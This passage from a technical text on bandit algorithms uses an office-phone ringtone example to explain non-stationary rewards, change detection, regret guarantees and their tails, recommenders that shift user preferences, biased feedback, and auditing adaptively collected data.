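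Disclosure is less useful to people who are not users. The phone's owner can read a notice and accept the experiments or switch them off, but a visitor waiting at the desk or a colleague sitting nearby cannot. The methods that make exploration acceptable to self-interested people give them a reason not to refuse, so they don't apply to bystanders, who have no way to refuse.

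## Preferences that change over time

With a decreasing schedule, the agent experiments much less on later visitors because it treats what it learned from earlier visitors as still true. That evidence goes out of date if people's preferences change. A colleague might move to a desk where vibrations travel through the wood, or get used to a sound after hearing it for months. In the second case, the agent's own choices have changed the preferences it is trying to learn.

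### Why the usual methods react slowly

After the 375/t schedule has run in the shared office for 10,000 calls, the assistant tries a given non-favoured signal at random about once in 80 calls. By call 100,000, it does so only about once in 800. This makes sense if the approval rates are fixed, but if they can change, the longer the assistant has been running, the more slowly it notices a change.

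Plain averages add a further delay. Suppose the assistant has vibrated 9,000 times with 70% approval, and approval then drops to 30%. After m more vibrations, the average is (6,300 + 0.3m)/(9,000 + m). It falls to 50%, the approval rate of the soft ring, only when m is 9,000. By then the colleague has approved about 1,800 fewer alerts than if the assistant had switched to the soft ring when approval dropped.

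Recovery takes even longer when a neglected signal improves. By call 10,000, the assistant has tried the soft ring about 535 times. If the ring's approval rate then jumps from 50% to 90%, its average approval across all trials needs another 535 trials to reach vibrating's 70%. Under this schedule, the assistant would not make that many more random trials of the ring until about call 720,000.

Researchers measure these losses with dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best arm in each round instead of one fixed best arm. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) prove that an agent whose regret is of order log T when rewards are fixed can have regret of at least order T/log T when an arm improves for a while, because it checks inferior arms too rarely. No agent can guarantee dynamic regret below order √T both when rewards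 are fixed and when they change.

### Keeping some exploration and forgetting old reactions

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum value for ε, such as εₜ = max{0.05, 375/t}. The assistant then tries each signal at random at least once every 60 calls on average. In the soft-ring example, this shortens the recovery from about 710,000 calls to 32,000.

A minimum exploration rate is not enough if the agent weights all past rewards equally. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) proves that epsilon-greedy can have regret of at least T/8 over T rounds after a single change, whatever constant ε it uses. In the paper's example, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 for roughly the first half of the rounds and 1 for the rest. The second arm's average reaches 0.5 only when the agent has tried it as often after the change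 as before it. Raising ε adds trials at the same rate before and after the change, so at least half the time the average does not reach 0.5 before the end. Explore-first is worse: its regret can be at least (1 − 1/K)T with K arms.

The averages therefore have to forget. A discounted average multiplies the weight of every past reaction by a factor γ after each round. For arm a in round t, with rewards xₛ from earlier rounds s, it is

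Σ γ^(t−s)·xₛ / Σ γ^(t−s),

where both sums run over the rounds in which the agent picked a. A sliding window instead counts the last τ rounds fully and ignores everything older.

Forgetting also erases evidence about signals the assistant rarely uses. At call 100,000 under the original schedule, a window of 1,000 calls contains an average of 1.25 random trials of each ring, and any given ring has none about 29% of the time. Epsilon-greedy therefore needs a floor on its exploration rate as well as a window. UCB needs no floor because it can calculate its bonus from the trials inside the window. As old trials of an arm drop out, the bonus grows and the agent tries the arm again.

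Garivier and Moulines compared windowed and discounted versions of UCB with ordinary UCB1 over 10,000 rounds. Two arms had fixed success rates of 50% and 30%. The third had a rate of 40%, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it rose to 90%. UCB1 responded quickly to the improvement because it had rarely tried the third arm, so that arm's bonus was still large. But it kept choosing that arm long after round 5,000. The windowed and discounted versions adapted to both changes much sooner, with the windowed version slightly ahead.

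### Restarts and change detection

An agent can also forget everything at once. With scheduled restarts, it takes these steps:

1. Divide the horizon into blocks of H rounds.
2. Run an ordinary bandit method within each block.
3. At the end of the block, delete all averages and counts and start again.

Change detection restarts the agent only when there is evidence of a change. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DAL*, combine a detector with any standard bandit method:

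1. Try each arm once, then run the bandit method for a set number of rounds, and repeat this cycle.
2. After each forced trial, test whether two different means, one before some point and one after it, explain that arm's rewards much better than a single mean.
3. If they do, delete all the data and restart the bandit method.

With epsilon-decreasing exploration, a restart sets t back to 1, which raises ε to 1 again.

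The test can detect changes quickly when it has enough data. With the threshold that Gerogiannis and colleagues use and a horizon of 100,000 calls, an assistant that applied the test to every vibration would detect the drop from 70% to 30% after about 60 vibrations. Detecting the soft ring's improvement to 90% would take about 45 trials. Under the 375/t schedule, those trials would be spread over about 4,300 calls, so even with a detector, the assistant still needs to regularly explore the signals it isn't using.

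The table compares the remedies in the office. In the middle column, we assume the assistant vibrates on nearly every call until it detects the change.

| Method | Time until the drop in vibrating shows | Regret when nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averages, with or without a floor of 0.05 | 9,000 calls | The floor costs at least 83 approvals per 10,000 calls |
| Discounted average, γ = 0.999 | about 690 calls | Of order T(1 − γ)·log(1/(1 − γ)) with UCB |
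| Sliding window, τ = 1,000 | 500 calls | Of order (T/τ)·log τ with UCB |
| Restart every 1,000 calls | up to 1,000 calls, plus relearning | The regret of one block, T/1,000 times over |
| Change detection | about 60 calls | The cost of forced exploration and false alarms |

Restarting the learner when preferences haven't changed can lose many approvals. By the Lai–Robbins formula, a good learner loses about 27 approvals in its first 1,000 calls and 45 in its first 100,000. Restarting it every 1,000 calls would raise the loss over 100,000 calls to about 2,700. Even a single false alarm at call 10,000 would lead the 375/t schedule to lose about 225 extra approvals over the next 10,000 calls.

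### Regret and the total amount of change

How often an agent should forget depends on how much the rewards change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure this by the total variation,

V = Σₜ maxₐ |μₐ,ₜ₊₁ − μₐ,ₜ|,

where μₐ,ₜ is the mean reward of arm a in round t. The drop from 70% to 30% adds 0.4 to V, whether it happens overnight or steadily over a year.

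Besbes and colleagues prove that the lowest dynamic regret an agent can guarantee is of order

(KV)^(1/3)·T^(2/3),

apart from a factor that is logarithmic in K. They achieve this with scheduled restarts of Exp3, a method that picks arms at random according to weights and makes no assumption about how rewards are generated.

The rate comes from balancing two losses. Within a block of H rounds, Exp3 loses about √(KH) compared with the best single arm, so the total over T/H blocks is about T·√(K/H). Because rewards change, the best single arm in a block also earns less than choosing the best arm in each round, which adds at most about HV over all the blocks. The two losses are equal when H is about K^(1/3)·(T/V)^(2/3), and substituting this gives the bound. When the paper's extra logarithmic factor is included, the office phone should restart about every 5,900 calls over a horizon of 100,000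 if one change of 0.4 is expected, and about every 1,270 calls if ten such changes are expected.

The agent is consistent if V grows more slowly than T. If people's preferences keep changing at a constant rate, no learner can make its average regret go to zero. In simulations with V fixed at 3 and two arms whose success rates rose and fell in waves, regret grew like T^0.70, close to the predicted T^(2/3).

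Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that versions of UCB with resets, windows or discounting all achieve the best order of regret for a given V. Regret can grow more slowly if there are only a few abrupt changes. Cao, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit*, add a simple change detector to UCB and obtain regret of order √(MKT log T), where M is the number of periods between changes. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that sliding-window UCB cannot match this, because its worst-case regret is at least of order T^(2/3) for every window length, even with at most one change. A short window makes the algorithm keep relearning small differences between arms, while a long one retains outdated evidence.

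### Methods that need no advance knowledge

Most of these methods need a rough estimate of how much will change, but nobody knows how often a colleague will change their mind. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) describes AdSwitch as the first method to achieve nearly optimal regret without being given the number of changes. AdSwitch identifies the best arm, then keeps using it while periodically exploring to check for changes.

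Many changes give the agent no reason to restart. For example, if approval of the full ring moves between 30% and 40%, vibrating remains the best signal. *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2021) counts only changes that cause large accumulated losses. The method doesn't need the number of these changes in advance, and its rate is at least as good as both √(ST), where S is the number of times the best arm changes, and V^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

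A method with a good regret rate can still be impractical. MASTER schedules several copies of a standard algorithm and restarts when the results contradict the algorithm's guarantee for fixed rewards. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis et al., 2024) reports that this test cannot trigger unless the horizon is at least 143 billion rounds, which is nearly four million years at a hundred rounds a day.

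Their own method tests directly for changes in the rewards. They compared it with MASTER and other leading methods in simulations with 100 actions and 50,000 rounds, averaged over 15 runs. It had the lowest regret in every simulation, including those with gradual drift, and the best results on all nine real-world datasets. The method's theory mainly covers abrupt changes, so the evidence that it handles gradual drift comes more from these experiments.

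Noise-free rewards make estimation easier, but an agent must still check other arms to detect changes, and checking adds regret. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) calculates this tradeoff for a simple noise-free case in which one arm may improve by a known amount. The agent must decide how much regret to accept from checking the other arms if nothing changes. With three signals, a gap of 0.2 and 100,000 calls, and ignoring constant factors, accepting a loss of 10 approvals limits the worst-case loss after an improvement to about 860. Accepting a loss of 100 reduces it to about 170, while an agent that never checks could lose 20,000.

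Zhang also proves that, with noise-free rewards, no single agent can match the regret of agents that know the amount of change in advance. In the worst case, a single agent's regret is higher by a factor of at least order (T/K)^(1/4). Finding the best method for rewards with little noise and an unknown amount of change remains an open problem.

### When the agent's choices change preferences

The methods above assume that rewards would have changed in the same way whatever the agent did. That is false if people come to like what is familiar, get bored with repetition or form habits. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, model a recommender that faces this problem. Each round has four steps:

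1. The recommender offers a menu of k items out of n.
2. The person's past choices determine a score for every item, through a rule that the recommender does not know.
3. The person picks an item from the menu with probability proportional to its score.
4. The recommender receives a reward for that item, such as advertising revenue, and the choice becomes part of the person's history.

Suppose a colleague is choosing between two signals, vibrating and the soft ring, and has picked vibrating 90% of the time and the soft ring 5% of the time. The probability of choosing each signal is proportional to its score. If familiarity raises scores, so that each score is 0.2 plus 0.8 times the signal's past share, the colleague chooses vibrating again 79% of the time. If boredom lowers scores, so that each score is 1 minus 0.8 times the past share, the colleague chooses it 23% of the time.

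Regret is harder to define when preferences change, because a different series of menus would have given the person different preferences. Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against the best fixed way of choosing menus, even if it knows exactly how the person's preferences change. Some menus yield high reward only after they have shaped the person's habits for a long time, and by the time the recommender learns which habits would have led to high reward, it may be too late to create them.

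They therefore compare the recommender with a smaller set of alternatives, the mixes of items it could produce regardless of the person's history. Their algorithm has regret of order T^(3/4) against the best mix in this set, ignoring logarithmic factors. This benchmark can be quite weak. For example, if a colleague is always indifferent between the three signals and sees two at a time, every mix in the set has the colleague choosing each signal on at most half of calls.

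The algorithm first learns the preference rule by keeping the person's history close to an even mix and observing small variations. It cannot try very different histories, because each round counts for less as the history grows. Raising an item's share by 0.5 takes at least half as many new rounds as have already passed, so fifty such moves in succession would multiply the length of the history by more than 600 million.

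The results apply only to rules that small variations can reveal, and only if every item keeps some minimum appeal. Agarwal and Brown see the analysis as an argument for diverse recommendations, since a person far down a "rabbit hole" may be hard to draw back out.

*Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) models people whose older choices have less effect on their current preferences. If the length of their memory grows more slowly than T and they generally prefer what is familiar, the recommender can achieve sublinear regret against nearly every mix of items. This means it can lead a person to choose almost any mix that is profitable. Regret in both papers measures the recommender's reward, so low regret doesn't mean that the person is better off.

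### Making people easier to please

Even if the reward is the person's own satisfaction, a learner may score well by changing what satisfies them. Suppose a colleague approves of vibrating 70% of the time, and of the full ring 40% of the time at first but 80% after hearing it for months. The full ring is better than vibrating under the later preferences, but it averages 0.3 fewer approvals per call under the original ones.

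Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated this effect with recommenders that maximized either immediate or long-term engagement. A third recommender maximized long-term engagement but also had to score well by users' initial preferences and by those they would have developed if recommendations had been random. The table gives the average total engagement under each set of preferences.

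| Preferences used to judge the result | Immediate | Long-term | Long-term, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender ranked best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create and worst by the other two standards. The researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain by changing preferences, so the result shows that the problem can occur, not how common it is. Like the recommender that maximized immediate engagement, an ordinary bandit doesn't plan to change people's preferences, but its choices can still change them.

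*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues against the reply that people who are content with the result have nothing to complain about, because behaviour is a poor guide to second-order desires, meaning what people want to want. Someone may watch a video only because it is eye-catching, and a system that records viewing time cannot distinguish this from a real preference. The system may then influence people in ways they would reject on reflection.

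Judging everything by a person's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible objectives in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Using initial preferences can lock people into views they would otherwise outgrow. It can also make them miserable, as when an assistant pushes someone who wants to be a poet to become one, although they will hate the life once they have it. Planning only one step ahead removes some incentives to influence people, but it also rewards clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust.

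The same paper proposes allowing influence only if, under every set of preferences the person could come to have, the outcome is at least as good as leaving them alone. In the office, this would rule out getting the colleague used to the full ring instead of vibrating, because that outcome is worse under their original preferences. But when preferences conflict strongly, the only option allowed may be to do nothing, which would also exclude much useful teaching or therapy.

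*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests a looser rule that limits how far and how fast a system may shift preferences, compared with how they would develop under a baseline policy. This allows gradual change, but someone has to choose the baseline, and according to the paper, the right choice depends on culture and a person's stage of development. For the office phone, the baseline might be a period in which it always vibrates.

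Any such comparison requires a record of what people wanted before, which conflicts with the remedies for changing preferences. Once 1,000 calls have passed since the colleague got used to the full ring, an assistant with a 1,000-call window has discarded every earlier reaction. It can still use the window to choose signals, but its designer would need the older reactions to find out whether the assistant had adapted to the colleague or the reverse.

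## What a regret guarantee does and does not establish

Most of the methods described so far come with a bound on regret, of order log T, √T or T^(2/3). Even if preferences never change, a low bound can fail to protect the colleague in the shared office for two reasons. The phone's learner runs only once there, and that run may be unlucky. The learner also records reactions rather than contentment, so it may be maximizing the wrong quantity.

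### Four kinds of guarantee

Consistency, the weakest guarantee, puts no limit on the loss over any fixed number of calls. A phone that chose signals at random for its first million calls and only then began to learn would still be consistent, since its average loss per call would eventually fall to zero.

A bound on expected regret limits the loss over a given horizon only on average across many hypothetical runs. UCB1's proven bound for the office is 616 lost approvals in 10,000 calls. A phone that always rang softly would lose 2,000. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, implies only that at most 31% of such offices would lose 2,000 or more using UCB1.

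A high-probability bound applies more directly to a single deployment. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) explain in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* that a standard UCB learner can keep its regret to order √(KT ln(T/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For the office with δ = 1%, this is about 640 approvals, ignoring constant factors. The designer has to choose δ in advance because the learner uses it to set its bonuses. In the remaining 1% of runs, the only limit on the loss is the 3,000 approvals that the phone would lose by using the full ring every time.

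A learner that guarantees confident identification of the best arm names an arm at the end of the trial, with at most a δ chance of being wrong. This guarantee doesn't limit how many people get bad arms along the way, and a learner built for this purpose deliberately tries the runners-up more often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes "exploration sampling", which aims to choose a good arm after the experiment ends. If an arm has probability p of being the best, its share of the next wave of trials is proportional to p(1 − p). With probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, the three signals would get 49%, 40% and 11% of the calls, whereas Thompson sampling would give the leader 90%. Researchers used this design in a 17-wave experiment with about 10,000 participants to compare six ways of recruiting for an agricultural advice service in India.

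### Rare runs that go badly wrong

In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) study learners whose expected regret matches the Lai–Robbins bound exactly. They prove that for most continuous reward distributions, the probability that such a learner's regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x, up to values of x proportional to T. If a company installed the same learner in 100,000 offices that gave continuous ratings, the learner's regret would exceed 1,000 in roughly 100 of them, ignoring constant factors.

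Rare, large losses barely affect the average. A loss proportional to T that occurs with probability about 1/T adds only a constant to expected regret. Adding a constant does not change a bound of order log T, so two learners with the same bound can have very different worst runs.

The usual cause is an unlucky start for the best arm. At call t, KL-UCB, a version of UCB that achieves the Lai–Robbins rate, scores an arm with n trials by the highest approval rate q for which n·kl(observed average, q) is at most ln t. If the colleague dislikes the first m vibrations, vibrating's score stays below the soft ring's true approval rate of 50% until about call 2^m, so ten disapprovals in a row keep the phone from vibrating for about 1,000 calls. The chance of this is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. But each further disapproval doubles the wait while multiplying the probability by 0.3, so the probability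 of waiting more than x calls falls roughly like x^(−1.74). Fan and Glynn prove that this exponent is correct for KL-UCB with these approval rates.

As with the greedy learner, overrating an arm is less dangerous than underrating one. The learner could overrate the soft ring for equally long only if nearly every call happened to turn out well by luck.

Yes-or-no rewards are a relatively mild case. The exponent moves towards −1 as the two best arms get closer, and would be −1.15 if the soft ring's approval rate were 65%. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to much broader classes of rewards. Its upper and lower bounds match exactly when rewards take finitely many values, as star ratings do.

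All of this assumes that the learner's model of the rewards is correct. People's reactions often come in streaks, because someone in a bad mood may dislike several calls in a row. Fan and Glynn calculate the effect for a best arm with 80% approval and a second-best with 70%. If reactions are independent, the exponent is −1.34. If a person who approved of the best arm last time approves again 87.5% of the time, but a person who disapproved last time approves only 50% of the time, overall approval is still 80%. The exponent, however, rises to −0.58, and expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^0.42. Underestimating the noise is just as damaging. If normally distributed rewards have twice the variance that KL-UCB assumes, its expected regret grows at least roughly like √T.

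### The price of lighter tails

More exploration makes bad runs rarer. Fan and Glynn show that multiplying KL-UCB's exploration by 1 + b multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Doubling the exploration in the office would change x^(−1.74) to x^(−3.47), while the Lai–Robbins figure for 10,000 calls would rise from about 36 lost approvals to 72. The learner would also keep logarithmic regret if normally distributed rewards had up to twice the assumed variance. The extra lost approvals seem acceptable when a bad run would fall on one person.

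Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that a learner cannot make very large losses exponentially rare if its regret grows more slowly than every power of T for every set of means. It can do so if the designer accepts a worst-case regret of about √T. Their method replaces UCB's usual bonus, of order √(ln T/n), with one of order √(T ln T)/n, where n is the number of times the arm has been tried. The new bonus is much larger when n is small but shrinks faster as n grows, so the learner explores more at the beginning and less near the end. The chance of losing a fixed share of T is then at most about e^(−√T), ignoring constants in the exponent.

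A learner that knows the horizon T, the number of rounds, can also make large regrets less likely. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) considers learners with expected regret of order T^β. The lowest achievable probability of a regret above x is about e^(−T^β) if the learner knows T and about e^(−x^β) if it does not. With β = 1/2 and 10,000 rounds, the exponent for a regret above 400 has a magnitude of order 100 if the learner knows T and 20 if it does not.

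In scheduled exploration, the schedule determines how rare bad runs are. Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal (2026), in *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*, analyse learners that try any arm with fewer than g(t) trials and otherwise pick the arm that looks best. If g grows faster than log t, expected regret is at most g(T) times the sum of the gaps, plus a constant. The probability that regret exceeds the amount due to forced trials by more than x falls about as fast as e^(−C·g(x)), where C depends on the arms.

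The constant in the expected regret can conceal large losses in unlucky runs. With g(t) = (ln t)²/3, the phone must try each signal about 28 times in 10,000 calls, so a run without mistakes loses only 14 approvals. But at call 1,000, a neglected signal has had just 16 trials. The chance that fewer than half of 16 vibrations please the colleague is about one in 40, and a phone with that result loses 0.2 approvals per call until later trials turn out better. The extra exploration in the 375/t schedule makes such runs extremely rare. By the earlier estimate, their probability at call t falls roughly as t^(−11).

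Gupta and colleagues also ran 1,024 simulations of 10,000 rounds on each of six problems. One UCB method had the lowest median regret on four of them, so a designer who compared only medians would have chosen it. But its mean regret was much higher than that of the other methods, because a minority of its runs had very high regret.

### When the feedback is wrong

Suppose the colleague is too polite to complain about the soft ring, so its reported approval is 80% although its true approval is still 50%. Reported approval remains accurate for vibrating, at 70%, and for the full ring, at 40%. As with the polite nods at the start, the learner's best arm is now the soft ring instead of vibrating, although the colleague is not trying to influence the phone.

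A learner that achieves the Lai–Robbins rate would choose vibration on about 327 of 10,000 calls, the full ring on 24 and the soft ring on the rest. Its measured regret would be about 42 approvals, growing like log T. The colleague would actually lose 0.2 approvals on nearly every call, or about 1,940 in total, whereas choosing signals at random would lose only 1,667. The learner does worse than chance because it is effective at maximizing reported approval. Consistency, the expected and high-probability bounds and the identification of the best arm would all still hold for reported approval.

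Politeness does not always have this effect. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of users who misperceive rewards, describes a distortion in which a good outcome registers as good with probability u and a bad outcome registers as good with probability v. If the true approval rate is p, the recorded rate is u·p + v(1 − p). As long as u is above v and both are the same for every signal, the order of the signals does not change, although the gaps shrink. In the office, u is 1 for every signal, but v is 0.6 for the soft ring and 0 for the others, and this difference misleads the learner.

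If the designer knew these numbers, they could correct the reported rate to (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. The corrected estimate would need about four times as many trials as one based on honest reactions to reach the same precision. But as with complaints, the designer cannot tell from the reactions alone how much of the reported rate is politeness. Asking for comparisons instead of ratings does not solve this either. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) shows that comparisons lose their theoretical advantage over ratings if both are subject to a similar amount of bias.

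### What robust methods have to assume

Research on corrupted feedback usually assumes a limit, C, on the total amount of corruption. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) defines C as an upper limit on the sum, over all rounds, of the largest distortion of any arm's reward in each round. According to *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), an adversary can make an ordinary learner such as UCB abandon the best arm by corrupting only a few early rewards.

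Robust learners recover from this. In the first regret bounds for these learners, C multiplied a term that grows with the horizon. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) reports that the standard benchmark is now ordinary regret plus a separate term proportional to C. Some methods need no estimate of C, but the method in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) requires the learner to know it. That paper measures regret by the clean rewards, which is the right standard for the office.

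These bounds are useful if a visitor fakes 50 reactions, since C is then 50. The colleague's politeness changes the reaction to the soft ring on 30% of calls, so C is about 3,000 over 10,000 calls, which is as large as the greatest possible loss. If a bias never stops, C grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret bound.

Methods for persistent bias need to know something about its structure. *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud, 2022) studies evaluations that are prejudiced against one of two groups of actions. The learner knows each action's group and features, and the action's true reward is a weighted sum of those features. Without a correction, regret is linear when the best action belongs to the disadvantaged group and the best-rated one does not. To estimate the bias, the learner may have to use actions it already knows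 are not the best. The phone could not use this method with three unrelated signals and a separate bias for each, because it could not tell how much of a reported rate was contentment and how much was politeness.

### Auditing the averages

Even if the reactions are accurate, the averages in the phone's log can be misleading for checking its conclusions afterwards, because earlier reactions determined how often the phone tried each signal.

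Suppose a colleague approves of a phone's vibration with probability 0.7, and the phone vibrates a second time only if the colleague approved of the first. If the colleague approves the first time, the expected average is (1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85, and otherwise the average is zero. The overall expected average is therefore 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, well below the true 0.7. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that this happens because a signal with a lucky start gets more trials, which bring its average back towards the true value, while one with an unlucky start gets few trials to correct its low average.

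The bias can also be upward. If the phone stops testing after a first approval and otherwise vibrates once more, the expected average is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.805, above the true approval rate of 0.7. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that stopping when results look good, or reporting on an arm because it looks good, pushes the average up. A report on the winning signal may therefore overstate how much people like it. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) finds that the size of the bias depends mainly on the learner's effective exploration rate.

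Ordinary confidence intervals also become unreliable when data are collected adaptively (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2021, *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*). *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (2024) describes three remedies: reweighting the data, using intervals that remain valid no matter when the experiment stops, and working out the unusual distributions that adaptive sampling produces.

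Reweighting suits epsilon-decreasing exploration because the phone can record the probability of each choice. Let pₜ(a) be the probability that it picked signal a on call t, given everything before that call. The inverse-weighted estimate of a's approval rate is

(1/T) · Σ Xₜ/pₜ(a),

where Xₜ is the reaction and the sum runs over the calls on which the phone used a. A signal with a 10% chance of selection contributes on a tenth of such calls but counts ten times as much, so the estimate is right on average. UCB1's zero probabilities rule this correction out.

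The auditor can use the same weights for off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a different rule would have performed on the same calls. The auditor multiplies each weight by the probability that the other rule would have picked the signal the phone used, then adds up the weighted reactions for all signals.

### Why a falling ε makes audits harder

The weights grow as ε falls. Under the 375/t schedule, a single reaction to the soft ring has a weight of 80 at call 10,000 and 800 at call 100,000. These rare, heavily weighted reactions keep the inverse-weighted estimate from converging, even though every call adds data. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, stays near 0.045 however long the phone runs.

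An augmented estimator reduces the problem by starting from a prediction of the approval rate on every call and using the weighted reactions only to correct it. If the prediction is m, the score for a call is m + (Xₜ − m)/pₜ(a) when the phone uses the signal and m when it doesn't. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) weights calls differently in the final average and obtains valid confidence intervals, though without a guarantee that they are as narrow as possible. A simple choice is to weight each score by the square root of pₜ(a), which makes the random errors of all the calls about equally large.

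The minimum exploration rate of ε = 0.05, which helps with changing preferences, also keeps every weight at or below 60. The table gives approximate standard errors for the soft ring's approval rate, assuming that vibrating is the leading option from call 375 onwards and that the augmented estimator's predictions are accurate.

| Schedule | Estimator | By call 10,000 | By call 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
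| 375/t | Inverse-weighted | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| 375/t | Augmented | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 375/t | Augmented, square-root weights | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| 375/t with a floor of 0.05 | Inverse-weighted | 0.043 | 0.017 |
| 375/t with a floor of 0.05 | Augmented, square-root weights | 0.024 | 0.012 |

Better weighting helps at first, but only more exploration makes the estimates much more precise over time. The floor adds about 3,650 random choices over 100,000 calls, so the colleague approves about 610 fewer choices. This is hard to justify for a ringtone unless the audit will change what the phone does.

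An audit can also address a narrower question, such as whether the learned rule is better than the old default. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) compares the two and gives less weight to later data, when the learner explores less. Random exploration also helps, because audits tend to be more reliable when exploration does not depend closely on a reward model that may be wrong (*Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, 2026). *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) treats people's reactions as fixed, rather than as independent draws from one distribution, and relies only on the randomness in the learner's choices. This approach would suit a colleague whose moods come in streaks.

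None of these estimators corrects for politeness. They would estimate from the polite colleague's reactions that approval of the soft ring is 80%. That estimate would be wrong, because its confidence interval is valid only for how often the colleague reacts approvingly, and politeness inflates that rate.

### What to measure before relying on a bound

Before relying on a regret bound, a deployer would need to measure or record:

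- How often people report approval when they are content and when they are not, separately for each arm. This requires evidence from outside the system, such as an anonymous survey. About 40 candid answers per signal would usually be enough to distinguish 50% approval from 80%.
- Whether one reaction predicts the next, and how much rewards vary, since streaks and extra noise can turn logarithmic regret into a power of T.
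- The likely number of rounds and the smallest gap that matters to the people affected, to check whether the bound, with its constants, is below what a fixed default would lose.
- The spread of regret over many simulated runs, including the worst ones, together with the number of planned deployments and the largest loss that any one of them could accept.
- The probability of every choice at the time the learner makes it, and the lowest value that this probability can reach.
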